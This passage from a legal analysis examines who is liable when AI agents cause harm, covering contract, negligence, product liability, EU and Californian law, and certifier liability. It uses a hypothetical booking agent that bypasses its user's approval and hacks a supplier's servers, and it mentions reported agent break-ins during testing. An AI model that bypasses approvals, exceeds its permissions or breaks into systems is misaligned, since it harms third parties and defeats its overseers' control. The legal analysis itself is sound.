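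The majority looked at what the programmer knew. Both sides had used *deterministic* programs, which always produce the same output from the same input, so B2C2's knowledge had to be what Boonen knew between writing the code and the moment of the trade. The court asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he had set out to exploit that. It answered no to both questions. He had included the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority also thought the two customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, rather than about the terms of the contract. It held that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling the trades.

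Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. That was easy to answer, because B2C2 itself had attributed the trades to a major breakdown. He wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and did not accept that people who use computers agree to be bound by the results of every obvious malfunction.

The majority's view is demanding for deployers. The companies had chosen to let software trade for them and had not negotiated any right to review the results, so they were bound by the trades. As an example of such a right, IMDA suggests that a company that checks its purchasing agent's orders once a week could agree with suppliers that it may cancel within the week.

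The majority's test is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model, which may respond differently to the same request and make choices that no programmer considered. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses whose state of mind should count when such a system makes a contract with no human involved at the time. Suppose a supplier's website lists a $400 chair at $4 and the events firm's agent orders a thousand. No engineer or manager thought about chairs, so on the majority's test the firm apparently knew of no mistake and the supplier must deliver. On Mance's test the supplier could probably escape, because any buyer would see the error. If the agent's written reasoning included a remark that the price looked like a misprint, the mistake would be on record even though no person had noticed it. IMDA cautions that such text may not accurately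 show how a model reached its decision.

Members of IMDA's group saw problems with both approaches. A test based on the programmer's knowledge may let whoever controls an agent disclaim its unexpected behaviour, while a test of commercial reasonableness makes contracts less certain. Mance's test at least gives an answer about the chairs. The majority's reasoning also assumed that the software had stayed within its programmed parameters, and an agent with a broad goal and a browser has few such parameters.

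### Carelessness in choosing the level

Because the break-in was neither a statement to a customer nor a contract, the strangers whose files leaked would have to sue the events firm in negligence and identify something its people did badly. The UKJT's list of likely failings, as A&O Shearman reports it, is mostly about professionals who use AI. It includes choosing an unsuitable model, failing to properly check a new or untested system, and not overseeing its output. IMDA's group added that a deployer can be at fault for its choice of task.

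A firm can be careless by setting an agent to work on something where errors are serious and hard to reverse, or by granting it permissions that the task does not require. A booking agent may need a calendar and a payment card with a low limit, but not a tool that runs code on other companies' machines. If the firm supplied such a tool by accepting a default setting, it would have to explain why that was reasonable.

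Approval points can fail because nobody is available to approve. In the code-fix case the approver was off work, and a careful deployer would have named a deputy or made the software hold the change until morning. The events firm has the same problem if its agent works at midnight and its approvers work from nine to five. A court could treat that arrangement as a decision to let the agent run unsupervised, regardless of the firm's written policy.

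The strangers must also show that better care would have prevented the loss. If they complain that the firm's prompt was too vague, the firm can reply that Alice's clear prompt did not stop her agent. They would have a stronger case if they pointed to a control the agent could not have ignored, such as a network rule blocking any server not on an approved list. A&O Shearman notes the UKJT's view that simulations with different guardrails could help to show whether a control would have prevented the loss, and that courts may draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records caused the uncertainty. This could include a deployer that kept no logs of what its agent did.

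Even a careless firm may not owe the strangers a duty. IMDA's group doubted that even Y's relationship with them was close enough, because accepting that it was might create a duty to the world at large. Some members thought that control over the agent could make the relationship close enough. On that argument, a deployer that decides where and when an agent runs is more likely to owe a duty than one that merely switches on a finished product.

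Pinsent Masons quotes the UKJT's view that damages may fall if a commercial user ignored warnings or failed to step in when errors first appeared. That could reduce what the events firm, which chose to rely on the agent, recovers from Y. It would rarely affect the strangers, who received no warnings and were not supervising the agent.

### What human approval is worth in court

Human approval helps show that a deployer took care, if the approver could realistically have refused. IMDA's group accepted that meaningful approval becomes harder to sustain as agents work faster on more complex tasks. It suggested reserving human authorisation for significant decisions and monitoring routine ones for exceptions. Approval by someone who has to clear hundreds of requests an hour is weak evidence of supervision, and the firm's own records would show how long each decision took.

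Human approval also changes the legal basis of the claim. An employee who carelessly approves a harmful action may have committed a tort, and employers are liable for their employees' torts at work even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. The UKJT applies this *vicarious liability* to an employee's negligent use of AI. If the firm removes the approver, the victim loses that claim and must show that the firm was careless to do so.

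The European Union's AI Act requires deployers of *high-risk* systems to oversee them. This category includes many uses in hiring, credit scoring and education, so it would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants but not a booking assistant. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider. They must also keep any logs they control for at least six months.

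The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. A claimant relying on the duties would have to establish which start date was in force when the harm happened.

A breach of the duties also does not automatically lead to compensation. PPC Land reports that in the Google case, the Munich court found that the relevant parts of the Act only added the option of complaining to a regulator and left civil claims unchanged. In a negligence claim under national law, a firm's failure to assign a competent overseer could still help show that it had not taken care.

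### California's AB 316

California has addressed by statute the argument that Air Canada tried. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added a section to the state's Civil Code that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not assert that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The rule therefore covers deployers as well as developers.

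The section still lets a defendant raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence on causation or foreseeability, and present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 316*. The events firm could not defend itself to a Californian jury just by saying that the agent acted alone, but it could argue that nobody would have expected a booking assistant to hack a server, or that Y had tested the product badly. It probably could not ask the jury to assign a share of the fault to the agent, which is neither a person nor an entity.

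Much of the evidence, such as logs showing that the agent ignored its instructions and devised its own plan, would support both the forbidden argument that the agent acted autonomously and the permitted argument that its act was unforeseeable. Judges will have to distinguish between the two. The statute also creates no new liability, so a claimant still has to prove that the firm was careless or rely on a ground of liability that does not require carelessness.

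### Why an agent is not an employee

Vicarious liability seems the obvious ground of that kind. An employer is liable for its employees' wrongs partly because it chooses their work, directs them and profits from what they do, as does a firm that deploys an agent. If the events firm's human assistant had broken into Z's servers to secure a booking, the strangers could at least have argued that the firm should pay.

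The UKJT concluded that English law does not allow the same claim for an AI. Mishcon de Reya explains that a party can be vicariously liable only for the wrong of another legal person who is liable in their own right. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it commits no tort for which its deployer could be vicariously liable. American law may be more flexible. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that the equivalent doctrine, *respondeat superior*, "could plausibly be extended" to AI agents acting for their designers or users.

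Dropping the requirement that the agent be a legal person would leave other problems. A court would need to decide who the employer was, since the agent gets its tasks from the events firm, its standing instructions from Y, and its general behaviour from the model developer's training. The court would also need a standard for the agent's conduct. That is easy for the break-in, because no careful human assistant would hack a supplier, but harder for mistakes that only software makes. Finally, employers are liable only for wrongs sufficiently connected to the job, and the firm would argue that hacking had nothing to do with booking venues. The firm could then rely again on the act being unexpected, an argument that vicarious liability seemed to rule out.

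The law of agency helps even less with a break-in, because it depends on what the principal authorised or appeared to authorise. It fits conversations and purchases better, where a company has put the software forward to deal with the public on its behalf. IMDA's group considered agency law briefly before concentrating on contract and tort.

### Duties that a deployer cannot hand over

English law sometimes holds a careful deployer liable for breach of a *non-delegable duty*, which an organisation still owes after giving the work to someone else. Hospitals owe such a duty to their patients, and employers owe one to provide their staff with a safe system of work. Schools, prisons and care homes may also owe one.

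The UKJT added these duties to its final statement, using the example of an NHS Trust (a public body that runs hospitals) that buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the Trust may be liable even if it took every reasonable step. It could then try to recover some of the money from the developer. This protects Herbosch's patient, who had no say in whether the hospital used AI, but not the strangers whose files leaked from Z, because the events firm had never taken responsibility for their safety.

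Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) point out in *New tech, old law part 2* that such duties are rare. On their account of the leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the organisation is liable when the *negligence* of whoever took over the work harms the person it had to protect. A patient might therefore have to prove that the tool's developer was careless, but not that the hospital was. If the developer had also taken reasonable care, and the tool failed in a way nobody could have predicted, it is uncertain whether the Trust would have to pay.

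## When is the developer liable?

The firms that made an agent can be liable even if no one was careless. Under *product liability*, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a *defect*, a failing in the safety of its product. The claimant must show that the agent was a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused a loss of a kind the law covers. In Alice's story, both Company Y, which built the assistant, and the firm that trained its model could count as manufacturers.

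### Is an agent a product?

American courts have long separated products from services, partly to spare professionals such as doctors and architects from strict liability, and have often asked whether a thing is tangible. Sharkey (2024) argues in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that courts should drop both distinctions for AI and instead ask whether a technology exposes society to grave, widespread harm.

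The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after allegedly becoming obsessed with chatbots on Character A.I., an app where users create and talk to artificial characters. The company argued that its chatbot was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the product liability claim go ahead. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain that she treated the app as a product because the complaint traced the death to alleged flaws in its design. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025) emphasises that the app was a product only for claims about defects in its design, not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. That limit should matter less for agents than for chatbots,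 because an action such as breaking into a server expresses no idea.

*Garcia* is still weak authority. The judge was deciding whether the case could proceed, so she assumed the allegations were true. She refused to certify an appeal in July 2025, according to the National Law Review, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article by Ramakrishnan, treats the question as open. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product, while a California trial judge decided in 2023 that social media platforms were not.

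More rulings should follow. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by the family of a man who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. That ruling concerned a parallel case in state court and did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In May, Google argued in defence of a similar suit that product liability does not suit chatbots' changing outputs, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

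In England, Y would probably escape strict liability. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers AI inside physical goods such as robots, but the UKJT thinks the Act is unlikely to cover pure software, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker, 2026). Whittaker sat on the UKJT's expert group. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, intends to review the Act.

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability law, lists software among products. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (the original text gave 9 December, until a correction in May 2026). Under the recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, in the legislators' text of the same law, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software counts whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.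 Information does not count as a product, a distinction similar to the one in *Garcia*. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

A deployer also takes on a manufacturer's liability if it puts its own name on another company's agent, or if it substantially modifies an agent and then supplies it or puts it into service. The events firm would therefore take a much larger risk by offering Y's assistant to its customers under its own brand than by using it in the office. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) highlights this risk for companies that sell branded agents.

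### What counts as a defect?

American law recognises three kinds of defect, which Sharkey sets out:

- *Manufacturing defect*: one item departs from its blueprint, as when a soft drink bottle explodes because of a hairline crack.
- *Design defect*: the blueprint itself is unreasonably dangerous.
- *Failure to warn*: the maker did not tell users about a danger that was not obvious.

The strangers whose files leaked would most naturally challenge the assistant's design. Most American courts would weigh the risks of Y's design against its benefits. A stricter version of this test, which few courts have adopted, requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. The strangers could propose an assistant whose software blocks it from any server its user has not approved. Y would answer that such an assistant could do far less for its users.

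An older test, from 1965, is whether a product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. It would help the strangers more, since hardly anyone expects a booking assistant to hack.

How much foreseeability matters also depends on the test. Ramakrishnan points out that the risk-benefit and warning tests are close to negligence in substance, and a maker can hardly weigh or warn of a danger that nobody could have known about. Y can therefore still argue that the break-in was a surprise, even though people often call this kind of claim strict liability. That argument is weaker under the expectations test, which is based on what the product did.

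The European definition resembles the expectations test. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large has a right to expect, or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses and any ability it has to learn after sale, but the claimant need not show that the maker could foresee the danger. European Union lawmakers added in the recitals that a manufacturer whose design lets a product "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for resulting harm. A manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, so Y's warning that its agent "may take unexpected actions" would not protect Y if the assistant were otherwise defective.

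### Easier proof, but for few kinds of loss

Claimants under the directive must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm suffered. Missing logs can trigger the presumption where the law requires the product to keep them. A court must also presume a defect when an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle. An agent hacking a server to book an exercise class is arguably an obvious malfunction too.

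Another presumption applies when complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then has only to show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is *likely*. Someone suing over an AI system can qualify without explaining how it works. Manufacturers may rebut all these presumptions.

The rules on loss are much less generous. Suppose Y launches its assistant in the EU on 10 December 2026, and the break-in happens a month later:

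| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Z's downtime and repair costs | No. Only natural persons can claim, and Z is a company |
| The leak of a stranger's private files | No. The directive treats leaks separately from the destruction of data |
| Money a stranger loses to identity thieves | Probably not. Purely financial loss cannot found a claim |
| Family photographs that the agent deletes for good | Yes, since the owner did not use them for work |
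| A medically recognised psychological illness | Yes, in principle |

The victims in Alice's case would therefore gain almost nothing from Europe's new product liability directive. The strangers might instead claim under data protection law, which the directive does not affect. Product liability in the United States also mainly covers injury to people and damage to property. When an agent's harms are mostly lost money and exposed data, which losses the law covers may matter more than whether software counts as a product.

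### Can a published failure defeat the development-risk defence?

Even if the loss qualifies, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This *development-risk defence* matters most for emergent behaviour. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so Y could not succeed by showing only that its own engineers were unaware of the defect.

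Y would have to prove that the defect was undiscoverable, which is harder than proving that the accident was surprising. If the defect was the agent's readiness to break into systems to finish a task, a firm launching in December, after the Hugging Face incident, could have tested for it. Y would have to show that no available test would have revealed that tendency in its own product.

The timing rule also favours claimants. A product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the firm can update it, which for a cloud agent usually means its whole life. The European Union text refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or" during the period of control, so a manufacturer might argue that ignorance at launch is enough for a defence. But the recital mentions only the period of control, which suggests that Y must keep up with newly published failures.

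In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court read the 1985 law's development-risk defence strictly. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood services knew that some donations carried the virus, but for years they had no test to identify which. The court rejected the defence because the danger was known. Makers of agents are in a similar position if they know that a few runs in many thousands will end in a break-in but cannot tell which ones. The decision does not bind courts in the EU, and a specific virus is a more definite danger than "agents sometimes misbehave". Even so, a published class of failure that is precise enough for engineers to test for should usually defeat the defence. General knowledge that agents are unpredictable is probably not enough, because it gives a manufacturer nothing in particular to look for.

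The defence would therefore still apply to truly new behaviour, such as a failure that appears only when agents from several firms interact in a way nobody has seen or could have simulated. The recital on unexpected behaviour does not rule this out, because it is guidance on how courts should judge defects and cannot remove a defence that the articles grant.

Member states may remove the development-risk defence. They can keep existing national rules that exclude it if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, or introduce new exclusions for specific categories of product on public-interest grounds. A state could choose AI agents as one such category. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Hungary restricts it for medicines. A Finnish claimant could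 therefore win against an agent's manufacturer where a German claimant would lose on the same facts.

### A directive that most countries had not yet adopted

Member states must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, by Reed Smith's count, and Baird (2026) gave the same number in September. Twelve states had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. On 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

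The delay matters because a directive alone does not ordinarily create duties between private parties. If a state is late, claimants must rely on older national law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Products that reached the market before the directive's cut-off date remain under the 1985 rules. An assistant released in spring 2026 would normally fall under those rules, although a later upgrade that substantially modifies it could make it a new product.

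The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have helped in cases that product liability does not cover, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a parliamentary debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members asked for new liability rules and centre-right members answered that the AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a law that also covers testing and development, the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

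### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan thinks that negligence should remain the main source of liability for *foundation models*, the general-purpose models on which most agents run. American product liability applies only when someone sells or distributes a product, so it would not cover a developer whose internal agent escapes and damages another company, or one that lets thieves steal a dangerous model. The general duty to take reasonable care covers both. Ramakrishnan also worries that stricter rules would discourage developers from offering models whose benefits go largely to other people.

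American courts rarely recognise a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss, a weakness in negligence law that Ramakrishnan proposes to repair. Under existing doctrine, he argues, a customer defrauded by a developer's AI sales agent could no more sue the developer than someone who bought shares on the chatter of an escaped parrot could sue its trainer. Nor would tort law compensate a company that spent heavily on investigating a model that repeatedly entered its database without damaging it. He therefore proposes a duty to take care not to release agents that do things which would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them, such as hacking into a cloud provider.

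The other weakness is that a victim has to prove what the developer did wrong, but developers hold most of the evidence, and many outside experts have worked for them or depend on them for access. Under Ramakrishnan's *malfunction doctrine*, a claimant who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. He suggests that a model malfunctions if it does something seriously unlawful by human standards or violates a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. The doctrine comes from a rule that lets juries infer negligence from accidents that do not ordinarily happen without it.

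The inference is optional, so jurors could still find for a developer that had tested thoroughly and responded to known problems. The doctrine would therefore not make anyone pay for a break-in that reasonable care would not have prevented. Its main effect would be to give victims a realistic chance of settlement. It is hard to predict whether juries would use the inference so modestly, since a jury that has just heard how an agent hacked a company might regard the hacking as sufficient proof of fault. Ramakrishnan also mentions a stronger version, in which the developer would have to prove it had been careful.

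Ramakrishnan accepts that a claimant must also show that better care would have prevented the harm. Critics consider this a serious obstacle because nobody can trace a model's harmful act back to a missing test. He replies that American judges often relax this requirement once the carelessness is plain, as they did for people who developed cancer after exposure to asbestos.

### The "perfection tax"

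Other American scholarship from 2026 defends strict liability for malfunctions but objects to the usual definition of a malfunction. The current Restatement, an influential summary of American law, treats a product malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended. This works for an airbag, which the manufacturer intends to inflate after certain physical triggers. If it does so and the passenger is hurt anyway, it has not malfunctioned.

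Developers often define AI safety by the result they want, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Every crash or harmful output then departs from their intention, even if they were careful and the failure was unavoidable. If Y instructs its agent never to enter a system without permission, each break-in is a malfunction for which Y is strictly liable. A rival without such a rule might avoid that liability. Critics call this a *perfection tax* because it penalises developers for adding safety measures that cannot work every time.

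They propose returning to consumer expectations, which they regard as the original basis of strict liability. An AI system would count as malfunctioning if it performed more dangerously than consumers expected. Consumers who have received an adequate warning do not expect a system to remove every risk, so an accident alone would not prove a malfunction.

This answer is convincing for customers but less so for bystanders. Alice could read Y's warning, but the strangers who stored files with Z could not. If her informed expectations could defeat their claims, they would bear a risk they never accepted. European law avoids this because its test is what the public at large may expect. Ramakrishnan's proposal is also less vulnerable to the objection than a strict rule would be, because it refers to unlawful acts and clear expectations instead of the developer's intentions, and the developer can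 escape liability by proving that it took care.

### Fitting "defect" to control and knowledge

How strict product liability is in practice depends on how readily courts find a defect. If an accident is enough to prove one, the manufacturer is in effect strictly liable, but if claimants struggle to prove a defect, the rule works much like negligence. Economic analysis of law offers a way to choose a definition of defect, based on who can control a danger and who can understand it.

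On this approach, the manufacturer should be strictly liable for production mistakes and for serious dangers that users cannot recognise. Users should bear losses from dangers that are obvious to them, ordinary wear and misuse. The manufacturer should be liable for misuse only if it could have foreseen and cheaply prevented it. A car maker would be liable for a tyre that bursts because of a factory error, but not for one that a driver has worn smooth.

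Agents make the division harder because delegating a task reduces the user's control without giving the manufacturer control over each step. Users are also likely to misjudge the risks of a new technology. The developer would therefore be responsible for a hidden tendency to get round restrictions, since Alice could neither see it nor remove it. A user who turns off every approval after a specific warning, and gives the agent access to a company's live database, should bear more of the loss because they had both control and knowledge. If the developer had switched the approvals off by default, or described the risk only as "unexpected actions", the developer should bear more of it. The approach does not settle cases in which neither side understood a new emergent behaviour. Its advocates would then have to rely on who was better placed to discover it.

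### A vendor that makes its customers' decisions

Besides product liability, a software vendor can be sued as its customers' *agent* in the legal sense. Derek Mobley alleged that screening tools from Workday, which sells human resources software, had rejected him for more than a hundred jobs because of his race, age and disability. Workday answered that employers made the hiring decisions. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed Mobley to sue Workday as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the work of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. In May 2025 she let the age claims proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

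The legal agent in that case was the company, so the court did not have to treat software as a person. The ruling is limited to American discrimination statutes, which cover an employer's agents, so it does not make Y its customers' agent when an assistant hacks someone. But after it, vendors whose products choose between people have a weaker argument that the customer alone made the decision. Discrimination claims matter in Europe too, where discrimination alone does not trigger liability under the new directive.

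### The makers of general-purpose models

Unlike Workday, which sold a tool for a particular job, the firm that trained the model inside Alice's assistant sold something that others could use for almost any purpose. The UKJT's view is that such firms are seldom liable for unforeseeable uses, and Whittaker reports that this extends to uses without sufficient testing. This is reasonable up to a point, since a model developer cannot inspect every product its customers build.

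The opposing argument is that only the model developer can retrain a model that generally tries to get around barriers. Y can only add instructions, limit tools and block certain actions. This argument fits within existing American law. Sharkey notes that suppliers of defective components can be liable for harm that a finished product causes. She also notes that the US Supreme Court allowed claims against the manufacturers of turbines to which others had added asbestos parts, because the manufacturers should have warned of a danger they had reason to expect.

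The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the UKJT is concerned with unforeseeable *uses*. Booking a class is a foreseeable use of an assistant. The problem was the model's conduct, which might have appeared in any other task that met an obstacle. A developer would not answer that complaint by pointing to the variety of its customers' products. It would do better to argue that Y had removed a safeguard or ignored the developer's instructions. Under the EU directive, a component manufacturer can escape liability, but it must prove that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer.

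The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, would go further with its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states published in July 2026. The bill would treat the most capable models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A model's outputs would count as its product whether or not anyone foresaw them. Like California's AB 316, the bill would bar developers from pleading that the model had acted autonomously. A developer that blamed a customer's changes would have to prove that they had substantially altered the model and caused the harm. Ordinary prompting and routine fine-tuning would not count as substantial alterations.

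Under the bill, whether a model is defective also depends on its level of autonomy. Courts would ask whether an interactive model let people approve each action, whether a supervised model let them monitor it live and intervene, and whether a model running alone had firm limits and a way to stop it. A control that people could not realistically use would not by itself clear the developer, so a request for approval sent to Alice at midnight would be a weak defence.

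The bill has no legal force unless a legislature adopts it, and its drafters chose its findings to support its case. One finding is that developers are "best positioned to prevent harm". This is persuasive when the harm comes from a model's general tendencies, but much less so when a deployer gives an agent needless access to a live database. The bill is also less radical than its clause on unforeseen outputs suggests, because a claimant would still have to prove a defect under the state's existing law, and the bill does not extend that law to purely financial losses such as Z's.

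## Can an auditor or certifier be liable?

Suppose Y had paid an outside certifier to test its assistant before launch, and the certifier had certified that the agent would always stop for its user's approval before a consequential step. After the break-in, Y could sue the certifier for breach of contract. The events firm chose the assistant because of the certificate, but it has no contract with the certifier, and neither do Z and the strangers whose files leaked. They would have to persuade a court that the certifier owed them a duty of care even though they never hired it. Courts have often rejected such claims against accountants, ship surveyors and product testers.

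### Accountants and lenders

In *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court narrowly limited accountants' liability to third parties for negligence. The accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified a balance sheet showing that a rubber importer was worth about $1 million when it was insolvent. They supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders but not knowing which lenders. Ultramares lent money after seeing a copy and lost it when the importer collapsed. Chief Judge Cardozo rejected the negligence claim because one careless slip could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He allowed a new trial for fraud, since a jury might find that the accountants had no genuine belief in what they certified. Many American states now also allow negligence claims by a limited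 group that the accountant knew would receive the work and rely on it.

The House of Lords reached a similar result in *Caparo Industries plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo took over an electrical goods company, Fidelity, after reading audited accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million. Caparo alleged that the accounts should have shown a loss of more than £400,000. The auditors could have foreseen a takeover bid, but they owed Caparo no duty of care. Company law requires audits so that shareholders as a body can supervise the directors, whereas Caparo had used this one to make an investment decision. To establish a duty, an investor would have to show that the auditors knew their statement would reach the investor in connection with a particular kind of transaction, and that the investor would probably rely on it.

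### Ships, aircraft, shoes and implants

Cargo owners also lost in *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock* (1995), although their loss was physical. In 1986 the *Nicholas H* developed cracks in its hull while carrying their cargo. A surveyor from a classification society, a body that inspects ships and certifies their condition, first called for permanent repairs and then let the ship sail with temporary welding. It sank within days. Because the law capped the shipowner's liability, the cargo owners recovered only $500,000 of their loss of about $6 million from the shipowner, and they sued the society for the rest.

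The House of Lords assumed that the surveyor had been careless but rejected the claim by four to one. The cargo owners had not dealt with the society or shown that they relied on it. Lord Steyn also thought that a duty would upset the international rules dividing risk between shipowners and cargo owners, and might make societies reluctant to survey the riskiest ships. Lord Lloyd, dissenting, stressed that the ship could not have sailed without the surveyor's approval.

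English law is more favourable to claimants who are physically injured. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), an inspector had certified a home-built light aircraft as fit to fly, although its propeller did not match its gearbox. The aircraft crashed and injured a passenger. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed the passenger a duty of care, whether or not the passenger had known about the certificate.

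In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corporation* (1969), a Californian shopper slipped on her kitchen floor in new shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal. She alleged that she had bought them because of the seal and that Hearst, the magazine's publisher, had tested them carelessly or not at all. The appeal court let her sue for negligent misrepresentation because Hearst had endorsed the shoes for its own profit to encourage people to buy them. But the court rejected strict liability and held that the seal implied only that Hearst had tested samples and found the general design and materials satisfactory, so Hearst would not be liable for a defect in an individual pair.

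In the breast implant cases, the law required the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) to get approval from a *notified body* before selling its implants in the EU. A notified body is a private firm that a member state authorises to check products. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system and visited its premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, but never examined its business records or had the implants inspected. PIP had filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone, a fraud that French regulators uncovered in 2010.

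Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued the certifier TÜV for €40,000. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15, 2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once evidence suggested that a device broke the rules. The court also held that the rules aimed to protect patients, but that national law decided whether patients could claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim because nothing had given TÜV cause for suspicion.

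French courts were less forgiving. In 2018 the country's highest civil court overturned a judgment that had cleared TÜV, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent. TÜV had not checked PIP's purchase records, which would have shown that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the implants it sold.

### Who could sue the certifier of an agent?

When a claimant has lost only money, liability depends mainly on whether the assurer knew that this claimant, or a small group including it, would rely on the assurer's work for a particular decision. The events firm has a better argument than Caparo did, because the certificate was meant to persuade customers to choose the assistant. If thousands of firms saw the certificate, however, a court might share Cardozo's worry. A tester that wrote a report for one named buyer would be easier to sue.

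The strangers have a weaker claim, because they never saw the certificate and they lost money and privacy rather than being physically hurt. If a certified hospital agent moved a heart patient down the surgery list and the patient died, the family's claim would be closer to the one in *Perrett*.

Courts also consider how much control the assurer had over the danger. No one could lawfully fly the aircraft or sell the implants without the certifier's approval. The cargo owners in *Marc Rich* lost even though the assurer had control, so control is not enough by itself. Most testers of AI agents have less control, because a developer can usually launch without a certificate. The EU's AI Act uses notified bodies mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already needed outside approval. Providers of most other high-risk systems assess their own systems.

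*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes a regime that would give certifiers more influence. A platform could not refuse an agent acting in a user's account merely because it was automated, provided the agent met verifiable requirements on matters such as authorisation, security and audit records. The platform could still exclude uncertified agents. If a platform like Z had to admit an agent because of its certificate, the certifier could hardly deny knowing that Z relied on it.

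### What an autonomy certificate would vouch for

Feng and colleagues propose an *autonomy certificate* that would set an agent's maximum level of autonomy for one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. An outside body would then run its own private tests. This body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company.

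The certifier would be vouching for a limit on the agent's independence, not for its safety. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that needs only a simple approval to complete a risky task may be about as dangerous as one that needs no approval.

They also sketch a test for assigning levels. Testers run the agent on a set of tasks without human help, and if it reaches the required success rate, it is at level 5. Otherwise they add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until it succeeds, and the least help it needed determines its level. An agent that respected an approval step would get stuck when nobody answered, while one that bypassed the step would finish alone and count as level 5. The test could therefore have exposed Alice's assistant, but only if the tasks had included something like an unavailable document and a sleeping user.

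Under the proposal, a change to an agent's model, tools or environment can invalidate its certificate. The developer must then apply again, though the issuer could handle minor updates faster. Feng and colleagues give the example of a new tool that can alter a database, which means the agent should ask for approval in more situations. If the events firm added such a tool itself, the certifier would have a good defence to any claim. An update by the model's developer is a harder case, because Y may have little say over its timing and customers may not notice it. A careful issuer would identify the exact version it tested and set an expiry date.

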